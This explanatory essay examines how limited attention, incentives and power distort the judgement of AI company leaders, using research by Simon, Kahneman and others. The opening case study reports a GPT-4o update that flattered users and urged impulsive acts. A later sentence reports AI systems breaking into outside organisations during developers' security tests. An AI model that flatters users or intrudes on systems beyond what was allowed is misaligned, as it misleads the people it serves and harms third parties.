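# How power and incentives distort the world models of technology leaders

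## What a distorted picture of the world is

Leaders of large technology companies decide what to build, when to release it, and how much risk to take on everyone else's behalf. They base these decisions on their beliefs about their products, their rivals and the future, and those beliefs can be wrong even when the leaders are neither stupid nor malicious. Leaders have little time, hear most things through subordinates, hold power over the people who might correct them, and would be richer or prouder if certain things were true. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are a hard case because several of their leaders continue to build the technology while warning that it could do catastrophic harm.

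A *world model* here means the beliefs a person uses to make decisions, including beliefs about how things are and what an action would lead to. Every world model leaves things out. Economists use the term *bounded rationality* for reasonable decision-making with limited time, attention, information and computing ability. Someone reasoning within these limits can have a rough picture of the world that isn't biased in any particular direction. A *distorted belief*, by contrast, is one that a person holds sincerely but that something other than evidence has pushed away from what the evidence supports.

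### One release decision, step by step

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew beforehand, so readers can trace how it went from that evidence to its decision.

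OpenAI staff ran the model through test sets, and these "offline evaluations" generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody ran a launch test for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The choice of what to measure can itself introduce distortion. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and it later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests drew on the same kind of rating. The company therefore relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, which favours a flattering model.

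Evidence then has to reach whoever decides. People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers talked mostly about tone and style, and no one flagged sycophancy by name in the hands-on testing. The decision-makers received encouraging numbers and a vague sense of unease. When subordinates fear the reaction, they can leave far more out of their reports.

Attention is the next possible source of distortion, since a busy executive may read the figures and skip the comments. OpenAI's account does not name any individual who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how long anyone spent on the testers' remarks.

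Someone then has to interpret the material. OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold a well-scoring update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording leaves the testers to prove a fault. Given the same facts, one could have asked whether to ship a personality change that trained people found odd and that no test covered. *Motivated reasoning* operates at this stage. It means gathering and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. People can seldom believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that looks reasonable to themselves, but an ambiguous test result easily provides one.

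This produces a belief (that the update is good for users), held with some degree of confidence, and then an act. The last step can also go wrong, because a person may believe a product is risky and ship it anyway. OpenAI shipped the update, saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. Seventeen months later, the company halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The new rule may have had little to do with that decision, because the stakes and public scrutiny had both grown so much by then.

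### Power and incentives

*Power* is control over resources or outcomes that other people depend on. For example, the person who wants to launch a product may also set the pay of the person testing it.

An *incentive* is anything a person gains or loses by an action or a belief, including money, status, belonging and self-respect. For example, if I have given ten years to a project, believing that it does good lets me think well of myself, whatever I do next. Financial incentives can be very large. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, held about 245 million of the company's shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth roughly $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November 2026 given in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This value is approximate because the share count includes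 some stock options. An incentive of this size is a reason to look for distortion, but it does not establish that there is any.

### Calibration, with numbers

How firmly someone holds a belief also matters, since a launch that makes sense at 99% confidence may be reckless at 80%. *Calibration* is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Suppose an executive makes 20 forecasts at 90% confidence, such as that the product will ship on time, the safeguard will hold, or the customer will renew. If she is well calibrated, about 18 come true. If only 13 do, she is right 65% of the time while claiming 90%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain that gap, because a calibrated forecaster making 20 independent forecasts would get 13 or fewer right only about once in 400 tries.

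Overconfidence of this kind may have nothing to do with her interests. One could check by sorting her forecasts by whether she wanted them to come true. If she gets 18 out of 20 right where she has no stake and 13 out of 20 where her bonus depends on the answer, her errors depend on her interests, unless the questions that affected her bonus were harder.

It is hard to judge a person's calibration from a few forecasts. A perfectly calibrated person who makes four independent forecasts at 90% will miss at least one of them about a third of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34), so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. For an event that might happen only once, such as humanity losing control of a very capable AI system, one can only look at the person's record on smaller questions and hope that it carries over.

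### Four explanations of a convenient claim

Suppose a leader says a product is safe to release, and the claim is false or suits her company suspiciously well. She may have made an honest error or hold a distorted belief. She may have made a *strategic statement*, a claim intended to influence others, whether or not she believes it. Or she may see the facts much as her critics do but care about different things. Outsiders often fail to distinguish these possibilities, though different evidence is relevant to each.

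| Explanation | What the leader believes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The claim, on a fair reading of poor evidence | People with the same information and no stake made the same mistake; her errors fall on both sides of her interest; she drops the claim when better evidence arrives |
| Distorted belief | The claim, sincerely | Her private words and personal choices match the claim, but her errors lean towards her interest, and she demands more of unwelcome evidence than of welcome evidence |
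| Strategic statement | Perhaps the claim, perhaps not | Private messages or internal plans contradict what she says in public; the claim changes with the audience |
| Different values | Much what her critics believe | She grants their probabilities and still acts otherwise; new facts leave her choice unchanged |

A leader's decision alone is not enough to tell whether his picture of the world is distorted. Suppose launching immediately brings a benefit of 1 unit and a serious fault would do 10 units of damage. Launching is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below 10%, and the evidence supports an estimate of 25%. One leader has convinced himself that the chance is 5%, so he expects a loss of 0.5 units and launches. A second leader correctly estimates 25% but counts only the fifth of the damage that would fall on his own company, so he also expects a loss of 0.5 units and launches.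 Better evidence could change the first leader's decision but not the second's, because the second leader's estimate is already correct.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, an advocacy site opposed to anyone building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives a stark version of the second case. An engineer thinks that everyone will probably die and that his own work hardly changes the odds, and he takes the salary and the respect in the meantime. He needs no false belief to do this. I would add that the belief that his work hardly changes the odds is a comfortable one, so even he may not be a pure case.

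Honest error explains the GPT-4o launch well, because most of the evidence was good and the crucial test did not exist. Distorted belief also fits, because a company with a finished product would want to ship it. OpenAI's own account, written a week after the event, includes nothing that would reveal a motive. Internal records could help, especially if they showed whether testers' hunches had counted for more on earlier occasions when they favoured a launch. Court cases sometimes bring out such records. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing models without necessary safeguards. The allegation is unproven, but proof that OpenAI acted knowingly would rule out honest error as an explanation.

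A convenient belief can be true. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make them very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set an example that rivals copy. This is a fair point about motive, but it is not an argument about the risks (thezvi does make other arguments, and grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems). Still, the belief is convenient enough that it is reasonable to ask how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Changing his mind would therefore mean giving up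 the company's whole project, which gives him a strong incentive to keep finding the evidence reassuring.

Arguments from motive are also weak because they fit almost any position. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for outside governance of AI, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the worries "made up". A cynic could say that Huang wants nothing to slow his customers down, and that the developers want to advertise how powerful their products are or want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his own warnings draw accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", the bending of regulation to a company's advantage. If self-interest would predict a warning and a reassurance equally well, we cannot use it to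 tell which is distorted.

It is also hard to tell how much a statement harms the speaker's interests. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI, even though a delay would seem likely to lose the company money. But the rise doesn't show that investors rewarded caution, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* also describes speculation at the time about mathematical breakthroughs at the top AI laboratories. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post from the same day in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for limits on superintelligence and said that this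 was "not a natural position for me". People are usually more willing to believe a statement that goes against the speaker's inclination, but how much more they should believe it depends on the rest of the speaker's record.

### Does the post change the person, or pick the person?

Even if leaders clearly shared distorted beliefs, that would not show that power had caused them. The pattern could be a *selection effect*, which comes from who ends up in a position, regardless of how the position changes them. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who could each found an AI company, 20 think the dangers are manageable. If only those 20 start companies, every founder will hold the comfortable view, even though neither money nor power has changed anyone's mind.

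Amodei gives a history of this kind about himself. He trained as a biologist, entered AI in 2014, and was working on its risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. He writes that his conviction that builders' choices determine the risk came before the company and led to it. If so, Anthropic's success cannot have created the conviction, though it may have strengthened it. He links to a 2016 research paper that documents the early work on risks. The evidence for his early optimism about managing them is mainly his own recollection ten years later, and people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

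Writings dated before and after an appointment are better evidence than memory of whether the post changed a leader's views. A comparison with people who held the same views at the start but never got the post is better still. Experiments go further by assigning power at random, but they use much smaller amounts of it. The cause of the leader's views affects which remedies are likely to work. Outside checks on the leader should help if the post distorts judgement, but if the route to the post favours optimists, a new leader who comes by the same route will probably share the old one's views.

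### Whose beliefs count in late 2026

A *frontier AI company* builds the most capable general AI models of its time. Few people lead these companies. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chair of the board. Sam Altman runs OpenAI with its president, Greg Brockman. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*). Elon Musk leads xAI, and Alexandr Wang has been speaking for Meta on AI.

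Anthropic's share structure shows how few people can control a company's shareholder votes. When the company went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Wise (2026) highlighted this arrangement in *Anthropic IPO Live* when the company filed its prospectus. As a counterweight, a separate trust elects a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the aim as insulating the company from investor pressure. That weakens one incentive that might distort decisions, but it also means that if the founders share a mistaken belief, shareholders cannot outvote them.

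The evidence on long-run risk is thin, which leaves more room for belief. Users exposed the GPT-4o mistake in a weekend, but nobody can expect such quick correction of a mistaken view about whether people will keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Leaders also lack some evidence that does exist, since OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Much therefore depends on general conviction. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give one core belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control, as the reason both to keep building and to set limits. That belief alone doesn't determine where building should stop, so they have to use their own judgement to decide.

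Much of the harm from a wrong judgement falls on people who had no part in it. KTVU reports that AI systems broke into outside organisations during 2026, several of them during developers' own security tests. It lists the AI company Hugging Face for OpenAI, three organisations for Anthropic, three companies for Google and one for Meta. None of these organisations had a say in how the developers set up the tests. According to Diario TI's summary of his essay, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei himself now argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

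## How limited attention simplifies what leaders know

A leader can have a wrong picture of her own company without wanting any part of it to be true, because there is far more to know than she has time to learn. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people decide under that limit. Economists of his day usually assumed that a decision-maker knows her options and picks the best one. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon set out what this requires. She must know what each option could lead to and, in most versions of the theory, how likely each outcome is. She must also rank all the possible outcomes consistently, however different they are in kind. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do or could make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. According to Competition Policy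 International, which reprinted the paper, his phrase for this limit, "bounded rationality", first appeared in his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon's alternative is *satisficing*. The decision-maker forms an idea of how good an option she ought to be able to find, which Simon calls her aspiration level. She then looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next, so she may have to decide on an offer of $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000.

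Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and has to sell by the third day. Her best policy is to refuse any offer below what she could expect to get by waiting. On day three she takes whatever comes, which is $16,000 on average. On day two only $20,000 beats waiting, so reaching day two is worth about $17,333 (a third of $20,000 plus two-thirds of $16,000). On day one she should therefore refuse $16,000, and she can expect about $18,222 overall. If she satisfices instead, taking the first offer above $15,000, she can expect about $17,778. She loses some $440 but doesn't need to know the probabilities, which real sellers seldom know.

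Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions that he tried, looking for a clearly good move left fewer than 100 variations to consider.

Aspiration levels also change, rising when good options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, so people usually end up with something they regard as acceptable. What counts as "good enough" therefore depends partly on how hard the search has been. Suppose a company wants a safeguard that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but its first three designs block only 90%. If the team now regards 93% as a good result, it may have learned something about what is achievable but nothing about whether 93% is safe.

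### What each department sees

Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the text of his Nobel lecture, traced these ideas to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two public bodies jointly ran the city's playgrounds. Their leaders seemed to agree on the aims and did not seem to be trying to expand their own organizations, yet they argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have moved money around until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. They couldn't, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

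Simon argued that when people cannot connect an organisation's goal to particular actions, they judge decisions by a smaller goal that they can connect to those actions. Their knowledge, experience and position affect which smaller goal they choose. He and his colleague Dearborn later examined what executives said after reading the same business case. Those from sales and accounting identified a sales problem, while those from manufacturing identified a problem of internal organisation. Simon attributed the difference to their work experience. Selection could also explain some of it, since people who notice sales problems may be more likely to go into sales.

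This difficulty is severe at an AI company. Nobody can work out what "benefiting humanity" implies for most daily decisions, so staff go by benchmark scores, user numbers and incident counts. A chief executive with a research background may think the company's models are falling behind, while one with a finance background may think it is running out of money, and both may be sincere and partly right.

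### How a firm searches

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked alongside Simon, extended these ideas to the whole company in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a firm starts looking for better ways of doing things when it misses a target, rather than looking continually. It bases its targets on its own past results and those of comparable firms. The search stays close to the symptom and to what the firm already does. If sales fall, people look first at the sales department and think first of a new price or advertising campaign. They tend to stop once the figures recover, whether or not they have found the cause. Later research gives some support to the idea that poor results trigger a search. Ketchen and Palmer, for example, found in 1999 that firms doing worse than their peers were more likely to change strategy.

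Cyert and March also explain how a firm copes with conflicting goals. It splits a problem between departments, lets each solve its part to an acceptable standard, and attends to the goals one at a time. A company can therefore push for speed in the spring and safety in the autumn without ever deciding how much of one it would give up for the other.

On this account, a company that meets its targets has little reason to look for faults that the targets don't cover. The GPT-4o launch fits, since good scores gave OpenAI little reason to look for sycophancy. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) adds that managers can also fail to search because they interpret poor results too favorably. If they persuade themselves that a disappointing quarter was a good one, they see no gap between result and target and have no reason to investigate.

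### Learning from too few cases

Levinthal and March argue that experience often fails to correct a leader's crude picture of the world, because an organisation has only a few cases to learn from, the cases are ambiguous, and its rivals are changing at the same time. The lessons it does learn tend to favour the near future, its immediate surroundings and its successes. Ford became so good at making the Model T cheaply that it had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Good work by staff can also keep a leader ignorant. If they handle each customer's complaint well, their boss has less reason to rethink the product, even though nobody has hidden anything from her.

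Success is especially hard to learn from. Suppose 1,000 founders each make three large bets, and each bet succeeds by luck half the time. On average 500 win the first bet, 250 win the first two and 125 win all three. Those 125 have no better judgement than the other 875, and about half of the 125 will lose their next bet. But each of them has a perfect record and can probably give a convincing account of the reasoning behind it.

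Real founders do differ in skill, so a perfect record is some evidence of it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are good enough to win 80% of their bets, and the other 900 win 50%. About 51 skilled founders and 112 lucky ones will then win all three bets. A founder who wins all three should raise her estimate that she is skilled from 10% to 31%, and should put her chance of winning the next bet at 59%. That is higher than the 53% she could have assumed at the start, but much lower than three straight wins can lead her to expect.

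Levinthal and March argue that organisations produce this error systematically. People tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on luck, so those who succeed repeatedly underestimate the risks they run. Organisations then promote them, which puts people with unusually favourable histories in charge. Where only the very best results count, taking risks can matter more than ability. If 100 careful managers always score 6 out of 10, and 100 gamblers score 10 one time in ten and 2 otherwise, the gamblers average only 2.8 but get all of the ten or so best scores.

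This theoretical argument, built on earlier research, gives a reason to expect overconfidence at the top but doesn't measure how much there is. Levinthal and March also think overconfidence can be useful, because most new ideas fail and a society may need some people who misjudge the odds badly enough to try them. That is less reassuring when a failure would hurt many people besides the person who tried.

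### Judging a plan by its own details

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the related error of taking an *inside view* of a plan, which means judging it by its own details, such as the steps, people and obstacles the planner can foresee. Taking the *outside view* means asking how similar plans turned out.

The inside view tends to produce optimism even when every detail looks reasonable. Suppose a company must finish five pieces of safety work before a launch, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. An executive who reviews them one by one will find nothing alarming, but if delays in one don't affect the others, the chance that all five are ready on time is only 59% (0.9⁵). The calculation also leaves out anything missing from the plan. If the executive had looked at the company's last ten launches and found that three were on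 time, she would have had a cruder estimate that allowed for surprises.

Limited attention favours the inside view, because an executive already has the plan in front of her but would have to look for the history of similar plans. Forecasters have turned the outside view into a formal method, reference-class forecasting, which depends on finding cases that are similar enough. A new AI model resembles earlier software releases in some ways and a new drug or a new kind of power station in others, and these comparisons could give very different estimates of the danger. A leader who says her project has no precedent may be making an excuse, but she may also be partly right.

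### When a simple picture works better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that a simplified picture can be an advantage. When nobody knows the true probabilities, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can outperform a complex model, because the complex model also fits random noise in the data.

Suppose a company has five teams, and each has finished two projects. Delays vary widely from project to project (a standard deviation of six weeks), while the teams' true average delays differ little (a standard deviation of one week). An executive who estimates each team's average from its own two projects will typically be off by about 4.2 weeks. If she uses the average of all ten projects for every team, she will typically be off by about 2.1 weeks. Separate averages are more accurate only when there is plenty of data. With 100 projects per team, their typical error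 is about 0.6 weeks, compared with 0.9 weeks for the overall average.

A leader still has to know which simple rule to use. Experience can help her choose and improve a rule if she can try it many times and see quickly when it fails, while the world stays much the same. Gigerenzer's objection is most reassuring in those conditions. Simon makes a similar point about firms in his lecture. In several of the theories he reviews, a firm that learns from experience would get close to the best possible policy if its surroundings stayed the same for long enough, though these theories generally assume that the surroundings change too soon for that.

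Users of frontier AI products give fast feedback on some faults, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. But each generation of models can do things that the last could not, so a rule that worked for one may fail for the next. For the largest risks, there may be no useful feedback at all. Levinthal and March observe that people who work in nuclear safety almost never experience a disaster, and so are likely to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Suppose each release of a model carries a 2% chance of a serious accident. A company would still get through 20 releases without an accident about two-thirds of the time. If the chance were only 0.1%, it would get through them 98% of the time. Twenty clean releases are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, which makes them weak evidence that the risk is low.

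*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how errors persist in settings like this. The paper is about organisations that use AI models to help them plan, but much of its argument also applies to human advisers. When a problem is opaque, people can't easily tell that the advice was bad, so they trust it too much, check it less, and rely on it again.

With so little data, a complicated forecast of catastrophe could easily mislead, so it wouldn't necessarily do better than a simple one. A simple rule such as "don't release a model if trained testers object" may still be wise, but it has to be justified by how bad a mistake would be. A leader can't defend her instincts about catastrophic risk by pointing to a good record in launching products.

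### How scattered error gets a direction

Limited attention alone produces errors in different directions. Suppose there are many reports on a new product, half of them favourable, and a large number of executives each have time to read three, picked at random. One in eight will see only good news, one in eight only bad news, and the rest a mixture. Many will misjudge the share of favourable reports, but their average estimate will be half, which is correct.

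Now suppose each executive wants to launch and stops reading as soon as she finds a favourable report. She still reads at most three. Half of the executives read one good report and stop. A quarter read a bad report and then a good one, an eighth read two bad reports and then a good one, and the last eighth read three bad ones. The favourable share of what each executive reads averages two-thirds. None of them has ignored or misread a report. They have satisficed, accepting the news they hoped for as good enough, and those who take their small sample at face value will be too optimistic.

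Some errors are consistently in one direction even without such a motive. The lucky founders and the planners with an inside view are both too optimistic, but they would probably be just as optimistic about plans they don't stand to gain from.

An organisation's broad goal doesn't determine which smaller goals should stand in for it, and Simon noted that a decision-maker's "self-interest and power drives" can influence the choice. An AI company, for example, could reasonably measure safety by the number of harmful answers per million or by the severity of the worst answer. If a new model does well on the first measure and badly on the second, someone who wants to launch it can sincerely find the first more meaningful. Someone with power can also make everyone else use that measure, and the staff will then look for problems only when that number gets worse.

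AI tools may ease some of the limits Simon described, since they can read far more than any executive. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that as analysis becomes easier to produce, it matters more who decides what deserves attention and whether the analysis addresses the right problem. His argument is theoretical, and he has no data to test it. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, make a similar point about how companies learn from customers. AI can summarise more comments than people could read, but someone still has to choose which findings to act on. Companies already tend to read market signals as confirming what they have decided, and a fluent summary is easy to quote selectively. De Freitas and colleagues know of no tested remedy, and consider it an open question whether AI summaries will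 reduce this habit or make it worse.

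## What holding power does to judgement

Only a few people in a large company can overrule the rest, and psychologists have studied whether having that kind of power changes a person's judgement. Most of their experiments give students or online volunteers a little power for a few minutes, or ask them to remember having it, while studies of executives involve people who have held real power for years.

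### The approach-inhibition theory

The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson set out the most influential theory in 2003. They built on an older idea that two systems regulate behaviour. The approach system moves people towards things they want. The inhibition system interrupts what people are doing and makes them watchful and anxious. They argued that powerful people have more rewards and opportunities, which activate the approach system, while people without power face more threats, punishments and constraints, which activate the inhibition system.

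The theory therefore predicts that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotion, think more automatically (quickly and without much deliberation) and act with less restraint. It predicts that people with little power pay more attention to threats, feel more negative emotion, think more deliberately and hold back. If a chief executive and a junior tester read the same report on a new AI model, with excellent sales forecasts and one unexplained failure, the theory predicts that the executive will tend to dwell on the forecasts and want to get on with the launch, while the tester will tend to worry about the failure and say little.

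Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University led the first meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of this research. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, totalling 269,534 participants. Sabey's team found good support for the theory, and found that power was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition. Power affected behaviour indirectly, mostly through emotion but also through attention and thinking.

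In *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from his own school, the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey says this differs from what researchers had mostly assumed, which is that power works by altering how people think. His team also found that power increases attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats. A powerful leader may therefore see the dangers nearly as well as anyone else but find the rewards unusually attractive. If so, telling her more about the dangers might not change her mind much.

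Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks it strengthens a person's existing tendencies. The research links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression and risky decisions. Sabey's idea is hard to test unless researchers measure those tendencies first, because both kindness and cruelty in a powerful person would fit it.

The number of participants doesn't show how much power matters. In a sample of 269,534 people, even a correlation of 0.01 would be clearly distinguishable from chance, though it would account for only a ten-thousandth of the variation between people. Strong support for the theory means that the effects go in the predicted direction, but they could still be too small to explain much of what leaders do.

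Other psychologists explain the same behaviour differently. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) argues that power makes people pursue whatever goal is most prominent for them. That goal usually comes from their role or inclinations, and often has little to do with pleasure. On this view, if a leader's role made safety the main goal, power might make that leader pursue it harder. Susan Fiske proposed in 1993 that people pay attention to those they depend on. Powerful people depend less on their subordinates and have many other demands on their time, so they pay subordinates less attention. This would happen even if power had no effect on mood.

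### How far people move towards advice

To study whether powerful people listen, researchers need to measure listening. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards an adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an executive thinks a safeguard will take 10 weeks to build. Her engineer says 20, and she settles on 12. She has moved 2 weeks out of a possible 10, so her weight of advice is 0.2. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the engineer, and 1 would mean she adopted his figure. Researchers usually record a 0 if someone moves away from the advice and a 1 if they overshoot it.

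People generally move less towards advice than they should. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in photographs, showed them an adviser's estimates and let them revise their own. On average, people moved 24% of the way towards the adviser's estimate (a weight of 0.24), similar to earlier results. An average like this can describe few people, because earlier work found that people often ignore advice completely, while some go about halfway and some adopt it in full.

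Researchers often compare people's judgements with the simple rule of averaging the two estimates. If the safeguard takes 14 weeks, the executive's first estimate of 10 was 4 weeks too low and the engineer's estimate of 20 was 6 weeks too high, but their average of 15 is only 1 week too high. If it takes 24 weeks, the estimates were 14 and 4 weeks too low, and their average is 9 weeks too low. The error of the average is never larger than the average size of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between the two estimates.

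Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is ideal only when both people are equally good judges. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight to give the advice is a²/(a² + b²), where a is the typical size of the executive's error and b is the adviser's. An executive whose errors are half as large as her engineer's should therefore give the engineer's estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A founder who gives little weight to advice may know more than her advisers. To show that power distorts judgement, researchers have to find that it lowers the weight people give to advice without making them more accurate.

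### Four studies of power and advice

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested this in four studies.

| Study | Participants and task | How power varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 people about to start a business degree; about four colleagues rated how far each one took advice | Participants rated their own power at work | More power went with slightly lower ratings for taking advice, after adjustment for other factors |
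| 2 | 63 students estimating tuition fees at seven universities | Participants rated their power in general | Correlation of −0.33 between power and weight of advice |
| 3 | 254 adults online, estimating the money in three jars of coins | Random assignment to write about having power, lacking power or recent meals | Weights of 0.19 (power), 0.28 (lack of power) and 0.26 (meals) |
| 4 | 126 students estimating tuition fees, with advice of mixed quality | Random assignment to write about having or lacking power | Weights of 0.19 (power) and 0.25 (lack of power) |

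The first study has the most realistic setting but the weakest result. The simple correlation between power and advice taking was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. It became significant only after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, how long coworkers had worked with the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader. The last adjustment makes sense because people who like a coworker may rate him highly on everything. But they may also think he is a good leader because he listens, and then the adjustment removes part of what the study was designed to measure.

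The third study is better evidence about cause because See and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups. People who had written about having power were more confident in their first estimates than people who had written about lacking it (4.32 versus 3.90 on a seven-point scale), but their estimates were no more accurate. They also gave less weight to advice than people who had written about their meals. The meals group behaved much like the group that had written about lacking power, so the difference seems to come mainly from feeling powerful.

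In the second and third studies, the "advice" was always the correct answer, slightly rounded, so anyone who ignored it would be less accurate. In the fourth study, See and colleagues instead used real estimates from earlier students as the advice. The high-power and low-power groups began with similar accuracy, but after seeing the advice, the high-power group was off by an average of $10,015 per university and the low-power group by $8,748. If power made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, although See and colleagues describe the high-power group as significantly less accurate in the paper's discussion.

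If everyone had averaged their own initial estimate with the advice, the high-power group's average error would have been $1,542 smaller and the low-power group's $498 smaller, a statistically significant difference (p = .013). The high-power group also overestimated how many of the seven answers they had right by about 2.8, compared with 2.1 in the low-power group.

Even so, ignoring advice probably explains only part of the $1,267 gap in final accuracy. Raising the weight given to advice from 0.19 to 0.5 would have reduced the high-power group's error by $1,542, or roughly $50 for each hundredth. The two groups' weights differed by six hundredths, which would account for about $300 of the gap. The rest could come from chance, small differences in starting accuracy, or high-power participants rejecting the wrong pieces of advice.

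See and colleagues think that power makes people take less advice by making them more confident. In all four of their studies, confidence statistically accounted for some or all of the link between power and taking less advice. But they measured confidence and did not manipulate it, so something else could have both raised confidence and made people less receptive. In the second study, they tested whether mood explained the result and found that it did not. This seems to conflict with Sabey's finding that power works mainly through emotion, but the study's 63 students are too few to settle the matter, and taking advice may differ from the bolder kinds of behaviour in Sabey's meta-analysis.

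A small difference in the weight given to advice can still change a close decision. Suppose again that a launch is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious fault is below 10%. A leader's first estimate is 5%, and her adviser says 25%. If she uses the low-power weight from the third study (0.28), her estimate rises to 10.6% and she does not launch. If she uses the high-power weight (0.19), it rises to 8.8% and she goes ahead. Had the adviser said 15%, she would have launched with either weight. See and colleagues did not test yes-or-no decisions, but they suggest doing so in later research.

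Other influences on how much people listen to advice seem to be stronger than power. In one of Wang and Du's experiments, people gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from someone they believed had been trained and 0.20 to advice from someone untrained. That difference is at least three times as large as the effect of power in See and colleagues' experiments, though the tasks and participants differed and the trained adviser's estimates really were better. Writing for a few minutes about a past experience also only weakly resembles running a company. Years of real control might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to it.

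### When powerful people listen more

How powerful people think about their position can affect how they treat advice. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity...*, began with 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel. The supervisors described how they saw their power, and 54 of their subordinates rated how readily the supervisors took advice. Feeling more powerful went with taking less advice among supervisors who saw their power mainly as an opportunity, but not among those who saw it mainly as a responsibility.

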